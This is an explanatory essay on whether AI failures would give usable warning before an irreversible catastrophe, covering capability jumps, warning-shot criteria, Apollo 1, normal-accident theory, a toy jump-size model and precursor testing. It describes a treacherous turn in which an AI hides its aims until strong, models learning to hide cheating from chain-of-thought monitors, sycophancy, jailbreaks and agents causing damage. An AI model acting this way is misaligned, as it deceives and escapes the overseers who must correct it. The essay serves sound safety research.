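# Whether AI accidents still give warning when capabilities jump or failures kill many people

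## Accidents, capability jumps and catastrophes: the question and its terms

Most technologies have become safer because people learned from their accidents. When an airliner crashes, investigators search the wreckage, and if they find that a faulty part caused the crash, the regulator can order airlines to replace that part across the fleet. Boilers, bridges and medicines have a similar history. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become safer in the same way, with developers learning from failures and fixing their causes before any system can do irreparable harm.

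The method depends on two assumptions, which hold so often that people rarely state them. First, people must survive the failure, with institutions that still work well enough to find the cause and change the design or the rule. Second, the next failure must resemble the last one, or the repair won't prevent it. The airliner crash meets both conditions, because many engineers and regulators survive it and the rest of the fleet carries the same part.

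A large enough leap in what AI systems can do might make both assumptions false. The first serious accident could come from a system so powerful that nobody is left to investigate, and the minor faults of earlier systems might have taught people little about that system. Researchers disagree about how large the leap would have to be, and about a middle case in which an accident kills thousands of people but society can still respond.

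### The main terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers or users intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds human intelligence, reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Developers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough, it finds a more reliable method, implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The written goal matched the developers' intention only while the system lacked other ways to satisfy it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an argument for worrying about misalignment on a large scale, which they call the Problem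 of Power-Seeking. The argument is that, under certain assumptions, advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as a means to their goals.

Bostrom calls the change in the sponsor's AI a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well while weak and acts on its own aims once it is strong enough to succeed. The system may have formed the electrode plan early and hidden it until nobody could interfere, or it may have thought of the plan only after it had the power to carry it out. Bostrom counts both cases as treacherous turns, and in both the system's earlier record looks excellent.

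An accident is harm that no person intended, as opposed to misuse, in which somebody uses the technology to cause harm. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes an accident in which Australian researchers, trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice, made a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A terrorist who engineered a human equivalent would be committing misuse. By this definition, a misaligned AI that works against its developers causes an accident, even if it acts purposefully, because no human wanted the result. Bostrom points out that the distinction can be unclear, since states that keep large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert knowingly accept some risk of a war that none of them wants.

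A capability jump, or discontinuity, is an increase in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Whether an increase counts as a jump therefore depends on which trend is used. Suppose scores on a test have risen by 3 points a year, and then a new system beats last year's best by 30. That is a jump relative to the trend over time. But if its developers used a hundred times the usual computing power, and earlier systems had gained about 15 points from each tenfold increase, then the trend over computing power predicts the 30-point gain. Anyone who knew the size of the project could have predicted it too.

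Gradual progress is progress without large jumps, and it can still be fast. Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion from an online reading group on his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A takeoff of eighteen months could consist entirely of small steps, so it would be gradual but would still leave very little time to hold an inquiry.

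The word "catastrophe" covers two kinds of harm. A mass-casualty accident kills thousands of people or more but leaves a society able to investigate and change course. If an AI system running a chemical plant released a gas cloud that killed five thousand people in the nearest city, the survivors could still close the plant and ban the design. An irreversible catastrophe cannot be corrected afterward. Human extinction would be one, and so would a permanent loss of control over AI, even if everyone were still alive. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in 2002 between "endurable" and "terminal" risks. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He reserved the term existential risk for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His AI example is a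 superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

An AI could do such a thing against human resistance only if it had something like a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence* defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Participants in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later discussion in the same reading group, looked for a historical example but did not agree on one. One of them proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Others answered that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945 was also disputed as an example, because the Soviet Union had already survived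 losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the idea of a decisive advantage depended on whether capabilities could jump rapidly and unexpectedly. He reasoned that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output.

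### The jump in Bostrom's argument

As early as 2002, Bostrom ruled out trial and error for existential risks, without assuming any jump in capabilities. He wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", which follows from the definition, since humanity would not recover from such an error. But people can still learn from smaller errors of the same type if those come first. For example, Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a large one. He added that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

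The argument therefore depends on a reason why misaligned AI, unlike meteors, would have no small impacts before the large one. *Superintelligence* gives a jump in capability as the reason. The book also contains a story in which learning from accidents goes well for years. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace both to errors of judgement by the AI, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group builds a general system that can improve itself. The group tests it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), sees only good behaviour, and lets it out, with fatal results for humanity. The earlier repairs corrected a lack of intelligence, so they do not apply to a system that is dangerous because it is intelligent.

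In this story the researchers raise the system's intelligence gradually while it is in the sandbox, so it isn't obvious that the treacherous turn needs a jump. But Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that the case for doom in *Superintelligence* combines a focus on alignment with the assumption of a sharp, discontinuous jump. He held that three of the book's claims rely on the jump: that one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a treacherous turn is likely, and that nobody can solve alignment by trial and error.

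A reader's summary of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, explains the reasoning. Without a jump, people would presumably encounter less capable systems first, and some of those would fail to hide their misaligned goals or would try to deceive people and fail. A decisive advantage requires one system to be far stronger than every other AI, which is hard to achieve if each new system is only slightly better than its rivals. The argument about failed deception is less secure than the one about decisive advantage, because it assumes that systems attempt deception before they are any good at it.

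Early doubts about Bostrom's evidence for the jump appeared in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn an enormous amount once it had internet access. One participant asked why its less intelligent predecessors would not already have read most of the internet. Cheap hardware raised the same difficulty, because developers would have bought more of it long before if it helped.

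By 2019, many people who worried about AI no longer based their concern on a sudden jump in capabilities. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a blog post from January 2019, reports that people at a conference on the subject had varied reasons for concern, and it distinguishes at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept without the others. Adamczewski found the same variety in published writing. Christiano and Grace still worried about misalignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump. They argued that if misaligned systems spread through the economy, human values could lose influence without any sudden event. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values.

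### Three cases and an objection

Adamczewski also considered what accidents would look like under jumps of different sizes. With gradual progress, AI stays at each level of capability long enough for people to gain experience with it, see small accidents and fix the misalignment behind them. With a moderate jump, accidents could kill thousands. He thought only a very strong jump would give "a single moment in which the AI causes an existential catastrophe".

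The ordering makes sense if the damage a misaligned system can do grows with its capability. When capability rises in small steps, the first system that fails visibly can do only a little harm. Its failure is a warning shot, meaning a survivable failure that shows a danger of worse ones while there is still time to act. After a larger step, the first visible failure may come from a system that can kill thousands but that people can still shut down. A very strong jump takes AI past the whole warning range, the levels of capability at which failures are visible but not yet irreversible.

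Adamczewski offered the claim about very strong jumps as his own impression and put no figures on "moderate" or "very strong". His gradual case requires small steps, but it also requires AI to stay at each level long enough for people to fix problems. A hundred tiny steps in a single year would meet the definition of gradual progress and still leave too little time for that.

A reader on the LessWrong page agreed that slower progress makes the problem easier, but was confident of safety only if takeoff lasted 200 years, and less sure the faster it went. The reader described a scenario in which accidents get worse over years or even decades, but alignment proves very hard, or aligned systems turn out to be much less powerful and people cannot resist tinkering with the unsafe ones. After each accident, the world disagrees about what to do. Some countries ban the research, while others speed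 it up because they think smarter systems will help solve alignment. The accidents keep getting worse until there is one from which humanity cannot recover.

Everyone in this story has ample warning, but they fail to remove the danger they know about, and that can happen without a jump. The reader called the story "just a thought" and gave no probability, so it cannot show that gradual progress would end badly, only that gradual progress isn't enough for safety. It also leaves Adamczewski's claim about very strong jumps mostly intact, if the claim is narrowed to say that a catastrophe with no smaller accidents before it needs a very large jump. A catastrophe that follows decades of smaller accidents may not need a jump at all.

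The person who summarised the essay on the same page raised a related concern that early misalignment might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people would keep using a system that is "aligned enough" to be useful. The commenter still expected humanity to cope, but admitted that this was mostly out of a general faith in people's ability to deal with problems.

The expectation of a warning has outlasted the 2019 debate. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, asks the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether a clear sign would appear before it was too late if his views were wrong. He says yes, and adds that if no sign came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured enough of the right things. His answer implies that a warning depends on what people choose to measure as well as on how AI develops.

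The size of a capability jump and the kind of harm that follows can vary independently, although Adamczewski's three cases tie them together, so that a bigger jump means a worse first accident. The size of the jump affects whether smaller failures come first, while the kind of harm determines whether anyone can act on the failure that has just happened. An ordinary AI system could kill thousands without any jump if a government put it in charge of something dangerous. The slow fading of human values that Christiano and Grace describe might never produce an accident for anyone to investigate, and might still be impossible to reverse. A very large jump in some harmless skill, such as chess, might hurt nobody.

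## What an accident must do to serve as a warning

Disagreements about whether AI will produce a warning shot are sometimes only about what the term means. Under one strict definition, a warning shot is an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. No AI failure has had that effect. Another definition asks only for an event that makes a substantial share of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk, but its proposer then set the bar at changing the minds of more than half of the sceptics. A critic replied that COVID-19 would probably fail the same test for pandemics, and that by this standard there might never be a warning shot for any existential risk.

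The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a topic entry on a web forum for effective altruists, requires a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people worry about later catastrophes, but it doesn't specify how many people must be persuaded. This excludes some famous cases, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. That accident reinforced a tightening of American safety rules, but AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of such events from the history of other technologies, describes the harm as too small to measure. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the same forum, uses a looser definition that requires only "a non-existential public display of misalignment". A chatbot that threatens a user in public would qualify, so warnings are common by that definition. One reader, who found the essay after AI agents broke into the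 model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, thought the break-in fitted the description.

Defining a warning shot by people's reactions also makes its effect true by definition. If an event counts only when it changes minds, the claim that warning shots change minds can't be false, so it doesn't help predict what will happen after the next accident. Defining a warning shot by what the failure shows leaves open whether anyone responds.

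People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, gives the example of the Cold War, when commanders came close to ordering nuclear attacks several times. Some people take these near misses as proof of how dangerous the situation was. Others point out that no city was destroyed and conclude that the danger was never great.

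### Evidence for engineers, reasons for governments

An accident can give engineers a real failure to study, including details that nobody would have thought to put into a hypothetical case. It can also give governments a reason to act, which is the use that *Preparing for a Warning Shot* emphasises. Officials find it hard to justify rules against an abstract risk, but after a visible failure they only have to respond to something that has already happened. Pauses in development or mandatory oversight, which look politically infeasible now, might then be considered.

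Aviation depends mostly on the engineering use. Governments already want safe aircraft, so investigators don't need a crash to persuade them and can learn from near misses that the public never hears about.

Mad cow disease, by contrast, helped prompt governments to act against genetically modified crops without teaching anyone anything about the safety of those crops. The disease spread because farmers fed cattle on meat-and-bone meal, which has nothing to do with genetic modification, and AI Impacts rates its relevance to the crops as low. Yet AI Impacts lists it, along with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to the crops between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets removed the products, and national bans followed.

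New laws are generally weak evidence that anyone has learned from a disaster. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a study of how crises affect policy, notes that many laws passed after a disaster just give existing programmes more money, without anyone checking whether those programmes worked.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, describes a hypothetical case in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025). A misaligned AI runs the machines in intensive-care wards, decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died, and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has lost interest. Elmore presents this as a failed warning, and politically it is one, but engineers could still use the investigators' finding, however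 late, as long as no more dangerous system had arrived in the meantime.

### Eight conditions for a warning that works

In 2026, writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable general systems) published a list of conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. Some are stricter than a narrower correction would require, because the writers had a halt in mind. The last column of the table separates what a halt needs from what a narrower correction needs.

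| Condition | Meaning | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Any correction |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the worst | Any correction |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | A halt; for a repair, the right people need only notice it |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive quickly, before people get used to them | Mainly a halt |
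| Unexpected | It surprises observers enough to make them reconsider | Mainly a halt |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | A halt; a repair needs the true cause |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Only a halt |
| Response available | A worked-out policy exists, with people in a position to promote it | Any correction |

The first warning is timely only if the response time, from that warning to a correction that works, is shorter than the time left before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent an irreversible catastrophe. A warning six months before that point is too late if the correction takes a year.

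The list resembles an older idea from political science, the focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues use the term for a sudden, fairly rare event that causes or reveals harm to a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Their study gives less support to hopes for one dramatic accident, because single events tend not to lead to new policy, which more often follows accumulated experience of a problem. Surprise can also hinder correction, because the people responsible can blame chance when they can say that nobody could have foreseen the event.

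Elmore argues that people must know in advance what an event would mean. This is compatible with the demand for surprise, because a person can be certain that an event would be important and still be astonished when it happens. Elmore had long thought about whether a machine could hold a conversation, and when she saw ChatGPT do so, she left her job in another field to campaign for a pause. Someone who had never thought about the question might have been just as surprised but drawn no conclusion.

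The ozone hole is a partial counterexample to the conditions that an accident be sudden and surprising. AI Impacts records that scientists had predicted the loss of ozone before measurements showed how widespread it was. The harm was a slow increase in skin cancer. Governments still agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. They had measurements that tied the damage to a particular group of products, and a response that industry could carry out.

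*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of a race to build general AI, supports the claim that a warning needs an available response. In the model, each developer compares its payoff from leading the race with its payoff from following. A disaster would hurt leader and follower equally, so the loss from it, D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out of the comparison. A warning shot that makes everybody raise their estimate of D therefore leaves the pressure to deploy first as strong as before.

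It can even increase that pressure. As an invented example, suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins the race and 20% if its rival wins. With D at 100, winning cuts its expected loss from 20 to 10. If a frightening accident raises D to 1,000, winning cuts the expected loss from 200 to 100, so the developer has ten times as much reason to hurry. In the model, a warning helps only if it leads people to change the payoffs, for example with a liability rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This result assumes that disaster hurts all developers equally and that the winner takes nearly everything. A company that expected to be blamed for its own accidents would calculate differently.

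The 2026 paper applies its list to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and considers it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response.

### A condition the list leaves out

An engineer would add that the failure must share a cause with the later danger, as when an airliner crashes because of a faulty part that the rest of its fleet also has.

Unlike a narrow repair, a halt doesn't need this condition. It would stop all frontier development, so it would prevent a later catastrophe even if the accident that prompted it had a quite different cause. This is why the list doesn't require AI to have actually been responsible for the accident.

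*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for halting frontier AI, describes a hypothetical attack in which a terrorist uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, to make the model help create a biological weapon. The AI companies reply that the jailbreak worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, and that the solution is a more intelligent model. The event would have been visceral, sudden and correctly attributed to AI. The companies might be right about the jailbreak, but their solution would do nothing about misalignment, as with the driverless truck in Bostrom's story.

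Under the common cause hypothesis, near misses and accidents have similar causes, so removing the causes of one prevents the other. H. W. Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, proposed it in 1931. Near-miss reporting depends on it, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) analysed sixteen reports of serious near misses from the French air accident investigators. They mapped the factors that contributed to each event and those that protected against harm, from the cockpit up to organisations and regulators. The two groups of factors were similar in number and appeared at similar levels, which the researchers took as support for the hypothesis. They also found signs that the factors might connect differently in near misses and in accidents. All sixteen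 events were near misses, so the study gives only indirect evidence about crashes. Wright, in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, similarly found "qualified support" for the hypothesis on railways.

Researchers can compare both kinds of event on railways and airlines because there are records of each, but nobody can compare an AI failure with an irreversible catastrophe before the catastrophe happens. The case for a shared cause therefore has to come from understanding how the failure works, for example by showing that the training method that taught a weak model to deceive its users would also teach a strong model to deceive them.

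### Why complex systems have accidents

One reason to expect AI accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After studying the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued in *Normal Accidents* that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems with two properties, if people run them for long enough. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in unexpected ways and operators get indirect or ambiguous signals about what is happening. The second is tight coupling, in which a fault in one part has large effects on others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over when a professor falls ill. Railways are tightly coupled, but their parts mostly interact in simple sequences. A nuclear plant has both properties, and several faults that are each harmless alone will eventually coincide there.

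Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. Their example of growing complexity is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each step before passing it on. Now a single neural network does the whole job, so engineers can't catch an error between steps. They added two properties that nuclear plants lack. AI is widely available, so failures can start anywhere in the world, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar data.

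In 2023 they classed AI as loosely coupled because few systems connected one model to another. They expected that to change, and it has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents, which are AI systems that act on the world with little supervision, using web browsers, programming tools and even bank accounts. One agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

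Perrow's theory thus predicts AI accidents even without a jump in capability or hidden aims. But it doesn't predict when they will happen, or whether an instructive accident will come before a fatal one. Accidents are also harder to learn from if each is a new coincidence of small faults, because repairing the faults behind one may do little to prevent the next. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling instead. For example, if a language model controlled a car, a screen could ask the user to confirm an action before the car carried it out. This would help with errors, but less with a system that deliberately hides its aims until it has a chance to act, since concealment doesn't depend on small faults coinciding.

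### Apollo 1 and air crashes

On 27 January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the fire as a model of learning from disaster. It argues that NASA was so close to having a working rocket that its engineers could find out "exactly what went wrong", and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon did so.

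NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, however, states that the review board had not conclusively identified any single source of ignition, though it thought an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin most probable. NASA's *Investigation and Analyses* describes an extensive search for the cause. Two people at a time took the spacecraft apart, working from a transparent false floor so as not to disturb the evidence. Investigators removed more than 1,000 items and took about 5,000 photographs, and experts examined individual wires under magnification. NASA brought in a second spacecraft to practise on before removing selected parts from the burnt one.

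The investigators did learn what had made a spark fatal. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, above normal air pressure, and a lot of flammable material. The fire raised the pressure, which held the inner hatch shut. Engineers then burned a full-scale mock-up under the same conditions. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, a journalist for *Time* reported that the test fire matched the real one "almost to a second". The board called for strict limits on combustible material and for a hatch that would open in two or three seconds instead of a minute and a half, changes that would protect a crew regardless of which wire had sparked.

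The Apollo 1 fire met the conditions that any correction needs. It happened before the mission flew, and it exposed faults that would also have endangered later crews. It was also a surprise. The astronaut Frank Borman, a member of the review board, testified that none of them had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft. The correction did not require a backlash against spaceflight. The board recommended that NASA still try to reach the moon before the end of 1969, but put safety ahead of the date.

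Air crash investigators look for causes well beyond the broken part. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation scheme for classifying human errors, which covers the unsafe act, the conditions and supervision behind it, and the practices of the organisation. A similar search after Apollo 1 found that nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. If Anyone Builds It credits such detailed inquiry with keeping fatal air accidents below one per twenty million flight hours.

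### Finding the fault in a model

When an AI model misbehaves, the same website argues, its developer instead retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but together had tipped the model towards flattery. This explanation is very close to Perrow's account of a normal accident.

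Some faults are much easier to find. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A person can read these instructions and delete the faulty one. Similarly, if an agent leaks private data because a web page contained a malicious command, investigators with the right logs can find the page.

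Even when nobody can locate the fault, a developer can keep an exact copy of an AI model and run it thousands of times, changing one detail of the input each time, which is an advantage over investigating the crash of an airliner that cannot be flown again. The Apollo 1 fire suggests that reproducing a failure this way could be enough for it to serve as a warning. NASA never identified the spark, but it could reproduce the fire and see which conditions made it deadly.

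Reproducing a failure requires records of it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of an agent's actions, information about its tools, and its chain of thought (the reasoning many models write out before acting). Public incident databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the contents may be sensitive. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues add that AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough for investigators to trace what happened, especially when several agents work together.

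They also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but its definition mostly covers harm that has already occurred. California's law, whose definition New York has adopted, also covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt. In both states, developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

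Even with good records, a model's failure may be harder to fix than a spacecraft's. NASA's engineers understood fire, so they knew that removing fuel would protect the crew from sparks they had not tested. A developer who trains a model against a reproduced failure may remove only the visible part of it. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's plan to cheat on programming tasks appeared in its chain of thought. When researchers penalised models for such reasoning, the models could learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping it. The developer would then believe the model was repaired, and the next investigator would have less evidence.

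## How large a jump removes the warning

A large enough capability jump could carry AI past the whole warning range, with no survivable failure first. How large the jump must be depends on how wide that range is. If AI systems start to fail visibly when they are a thousand times less capable than a system that could do irreparable harm, a hundredfold jump would still leave room for a warning. If the gap were only threefold, a fivefold jump could cross it.

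### A model of jump size

Simple arithmetic illustrates this comparison. The model below is invented, and its units of capability don't correspond to any real test.

If we put every AI system on a single scale of capability, we can mark three points on it. At V, a misaligned system's failures become visible. For example, it might delete a company's records in pursuit of its own goal, and somebody would notice. At M, a failure can kill thousands of people. At X, a failure can be irreversible. If V is 0, M is 4 and X is 10, the warning range is 10 units wide, with small accidents in the first 4 units and possible mass-casualty accidents in the other 6.

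Each new system is J units more capable than the last. Nobody knows how far below V the series started, so the first system past V is equally likely to be anywhere up to J units above V. It can't be higher, because the previous system would then have been past V already.

If J is at most X − V (here, 10), the first system past V must land in the warning range. If J is larger, the chance of landing there is (X − V)/J. For each jump size, the table shows the worst harm the first system past V could do.

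| Jump size (J) | Small accident | Mass-casualty accident | Irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 12 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 4% | 6% | 90% |

When J is 2, the first system that fails visibly can do only a little harm. When J is 8, the first failure is always survivable, but half the time it comes from a system that can kill thousands. When J is 20, nobody can correct the first failure for half of all possible starting points.

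The chance that the first failure is a mass-casualty accident rises with the size of the jump until the jump is as wide as the warning range. It then falls, because larger jumps increasingly skip mass-casualty accidents as well as small ones. Someone who comes to believe that AI will advance in enormous jumps should therefore expect fewer disasters that kill thousands of people but leave survivors to investigate.

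*A shift in arguments for AI risk* distinguishes gradual progress, a moderate jump and a very strong jump, and these results make the boundaries between them more precise. In the model, a jump is moderate if it is larger than 4, the distance from V to M, and very strong if it is larger than 10, the distance from V to X. By these definitions, the essay's claim that only a very strong jump leads straight to catastrophe holds, but such a jump need not be large by any ordinary standard. If X were at 1 instead of 10, a jump of 2 would skip the whole warning range half the time. The boundaries are also less sharp than the three cases suggest, since a jump of 12 is wider than the range but still leaves room for a survivable failure five times out of six.

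### Time to respond

A failure in the warning range must also leave enough time for a correction. Suppose the response time is two years and each system fails as soon as its developer releases it. With J at 2, the first system past V lands between 0 and 2, and the fifth release after it is the first one past X. If developers release a new system every six months, people have 2.5 years, which is enough time for the correction, but a new system every three months leaves them only 1.25 years.

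The jumps are the same size in both cases, and both would count as gradual progress. The response time therefore limits jump size more strictly than the width of the range does. With releases every six months, a two-year response spans four releases, so four jumps have to fit inside the range and none can safely exceed 2.5 units. With releases every three months, eight jumps have to fit, and the limit falls to 1.25 units. The first calculation, which ignored time, allowed jumps of up to 10 units.

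In the model, taking smaller steps at the same average speed makes the amount of notice more predictable but doesn't increase the average, so it helps only if that average is long enough for the response. When progress averages 8 units a year and the response takes two years, large steps are safer. Steps of 2 units every three months always give 1.25 years of notice, which is too short. Steps of 20 units every two and a half years give no notice half the time, but the other half of the time a system lands in the warning range and its successor arrives two and a half years later, which is long enough. At 4 units a year, small steps are safer, because steps of 2 units every six months always leave enough time, while steps of 20 units every five years still give no warning half the time.

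For this reason, a measure of how fast AI is improving can't show whether a warning will come. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes such a measure for detecting whether AI has sped up a company's own progress. It divides the capability gained between two successive frontier models by the time between them. The company crosses the threshold if the result is at least five times a baseline rate and the models came at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, its newest model can be compared with one from at least three months earlier. This is a sensible way to measure speed, but it would give 8 units a year for both the small steps and the large ones.

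These times hold only if developers keep releasing systems at the same pace while somebody works on the correction. If they stopped after the first failure, people could take as long as they needed. But every developer near the frontier would have to stop, because the first system past X might come from a company that had no accident of its own.

People may also need much of the response time to find out what a new system can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that frontier models now advance from week to week, while a large study of whether they help people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse. Under the faster of the two release schedules above, a system would already have a successor by the time a four-month study of it was finished. The paper suggests training a statistical model on earlier studies to estimate the danger of a new version from its benchmark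 scores, which are much easier to get. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set limit. This would shorten the response to ordinary updates, but it seems less suited to a large jump, because the earlier studies would not include any system like the new one.

### Systems that never visibly fail

So far, every system in the warning range has failed in a way that people noticed. A system might not if its job never exposes the fault, if its users mistake the failure for an ordinary software bug, or if it conceals its aims.

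Suppose each system in the range has an even chance of failing visibly. With J at 2, five systems land in the range, and the chance that none of them gives a warning is about 3%. With J at 8, one system lands there three-quarters of the time and two land there the rest of the time. The chance of no warning is then 44%, even though at least one system always lands in the range. With J at 20, the chance of no warning is 75%, up from 50% in the first calculation. Small jumps help because they give people several chances to notice a problem.

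But a warning may come too late to be useful. If J is 2, systems are released every six months and a response takes two years, only a failure by the first or second system leaves enough time to respond. At least one of those two fails visibly in 75% of cases. In about another fifth of cases, the first visible failure comes too late and from a system above M, so even with small jumps, the first accident people notice may not be small.

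The 3% figure assumes that each system has an independent chance of failing visibly, which is probably too optimistic. Successive systems from one developer have similar training and often do similar work under the same monitoring. If the first gives no warning because nobody keeps the right records, the next four will probably give none for the same reason. In the extreme case, where either all five systems give a warning or none does, the probability of no warning is 50%, the same as for a single system.

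### Tests for precursor capabilities

Developers can get warning before an accident by testing for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, an AI that can carry out a whole cyberattack alone was presumably able to find single weaknesses in software earlier. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, recommend breaking dangerous capabilities down into such parts, which would give warning before an AI crosses a red line. If people act on a positive test, it has the same effect in the model as moving V down the scale, which widens the warning range, though the test isn't a warning shot because nothing has failed yet.

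This approach assumes that a precursor exists, that testers can measure it, and that they will find it before the dangerous capability emerges. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) consider these assumptions poorly supported. Some developers call the gap between the two capabilities a safety buffer. If the buffer is smaller than expected, a dangerous capability can emerge between tests. It might also appear at the same time as its precursor, for example if a single improvement in training produces both.

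More frequent testing would help if the buffer is small. Developers can save and test intermediate versions of an AI model during training, so a jump of 8 units between releases might become four steps of 2 units between tests. But if the precursor and the dangerous capability arrive together, there is no warning range, and testing more often would not help.

There is now some evidence that precursors can come first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked a measurable precursor of a capability as language models trained. The researchers fixed their rules on one model family, Pythia, then applied them unchanged to two generations of OLMo, a family from the research institute AllenAI that they had never examined. In the first OLMo generation, after 8 billion tokens (small pieces of text), the precursor scored 0.43, above its threshold of 0.10, while the capability scored 0.71,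 well below its threshold of 2.0. The capability had passed its threshold by 12 billion tokens. In the second generation, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens and the capability only at 21 billion. The capability never came first in Pythia or in either generation of OLMo.

This result shows that precursors can give warning of a capability. It is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that nobody can be sure they will. The researchers already knew which precursor to measure, and nobody has a comparable list for the abilities that would let an AI escape human control. Warning also depends on the timing of tests. Someone who tested the first OLMo generation only every 20 billion tokens would have found both the precursor and the capability at the first test, and would have had no warning.

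### Intervals in the companies' own rules

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, included a rule much like the condition that J be no larger than the warning range. It set critical capability levels at which an AI model might pose heightened risk without further safeguards. Google aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, its data, the computing power behind it and improvements in algorithms. The early warning tests had to be easy enough that a model would pass them at least one such interval before it reached a critical level. Because this buffer was at least as wide as the interval between tests, at least one test should fall inside it.

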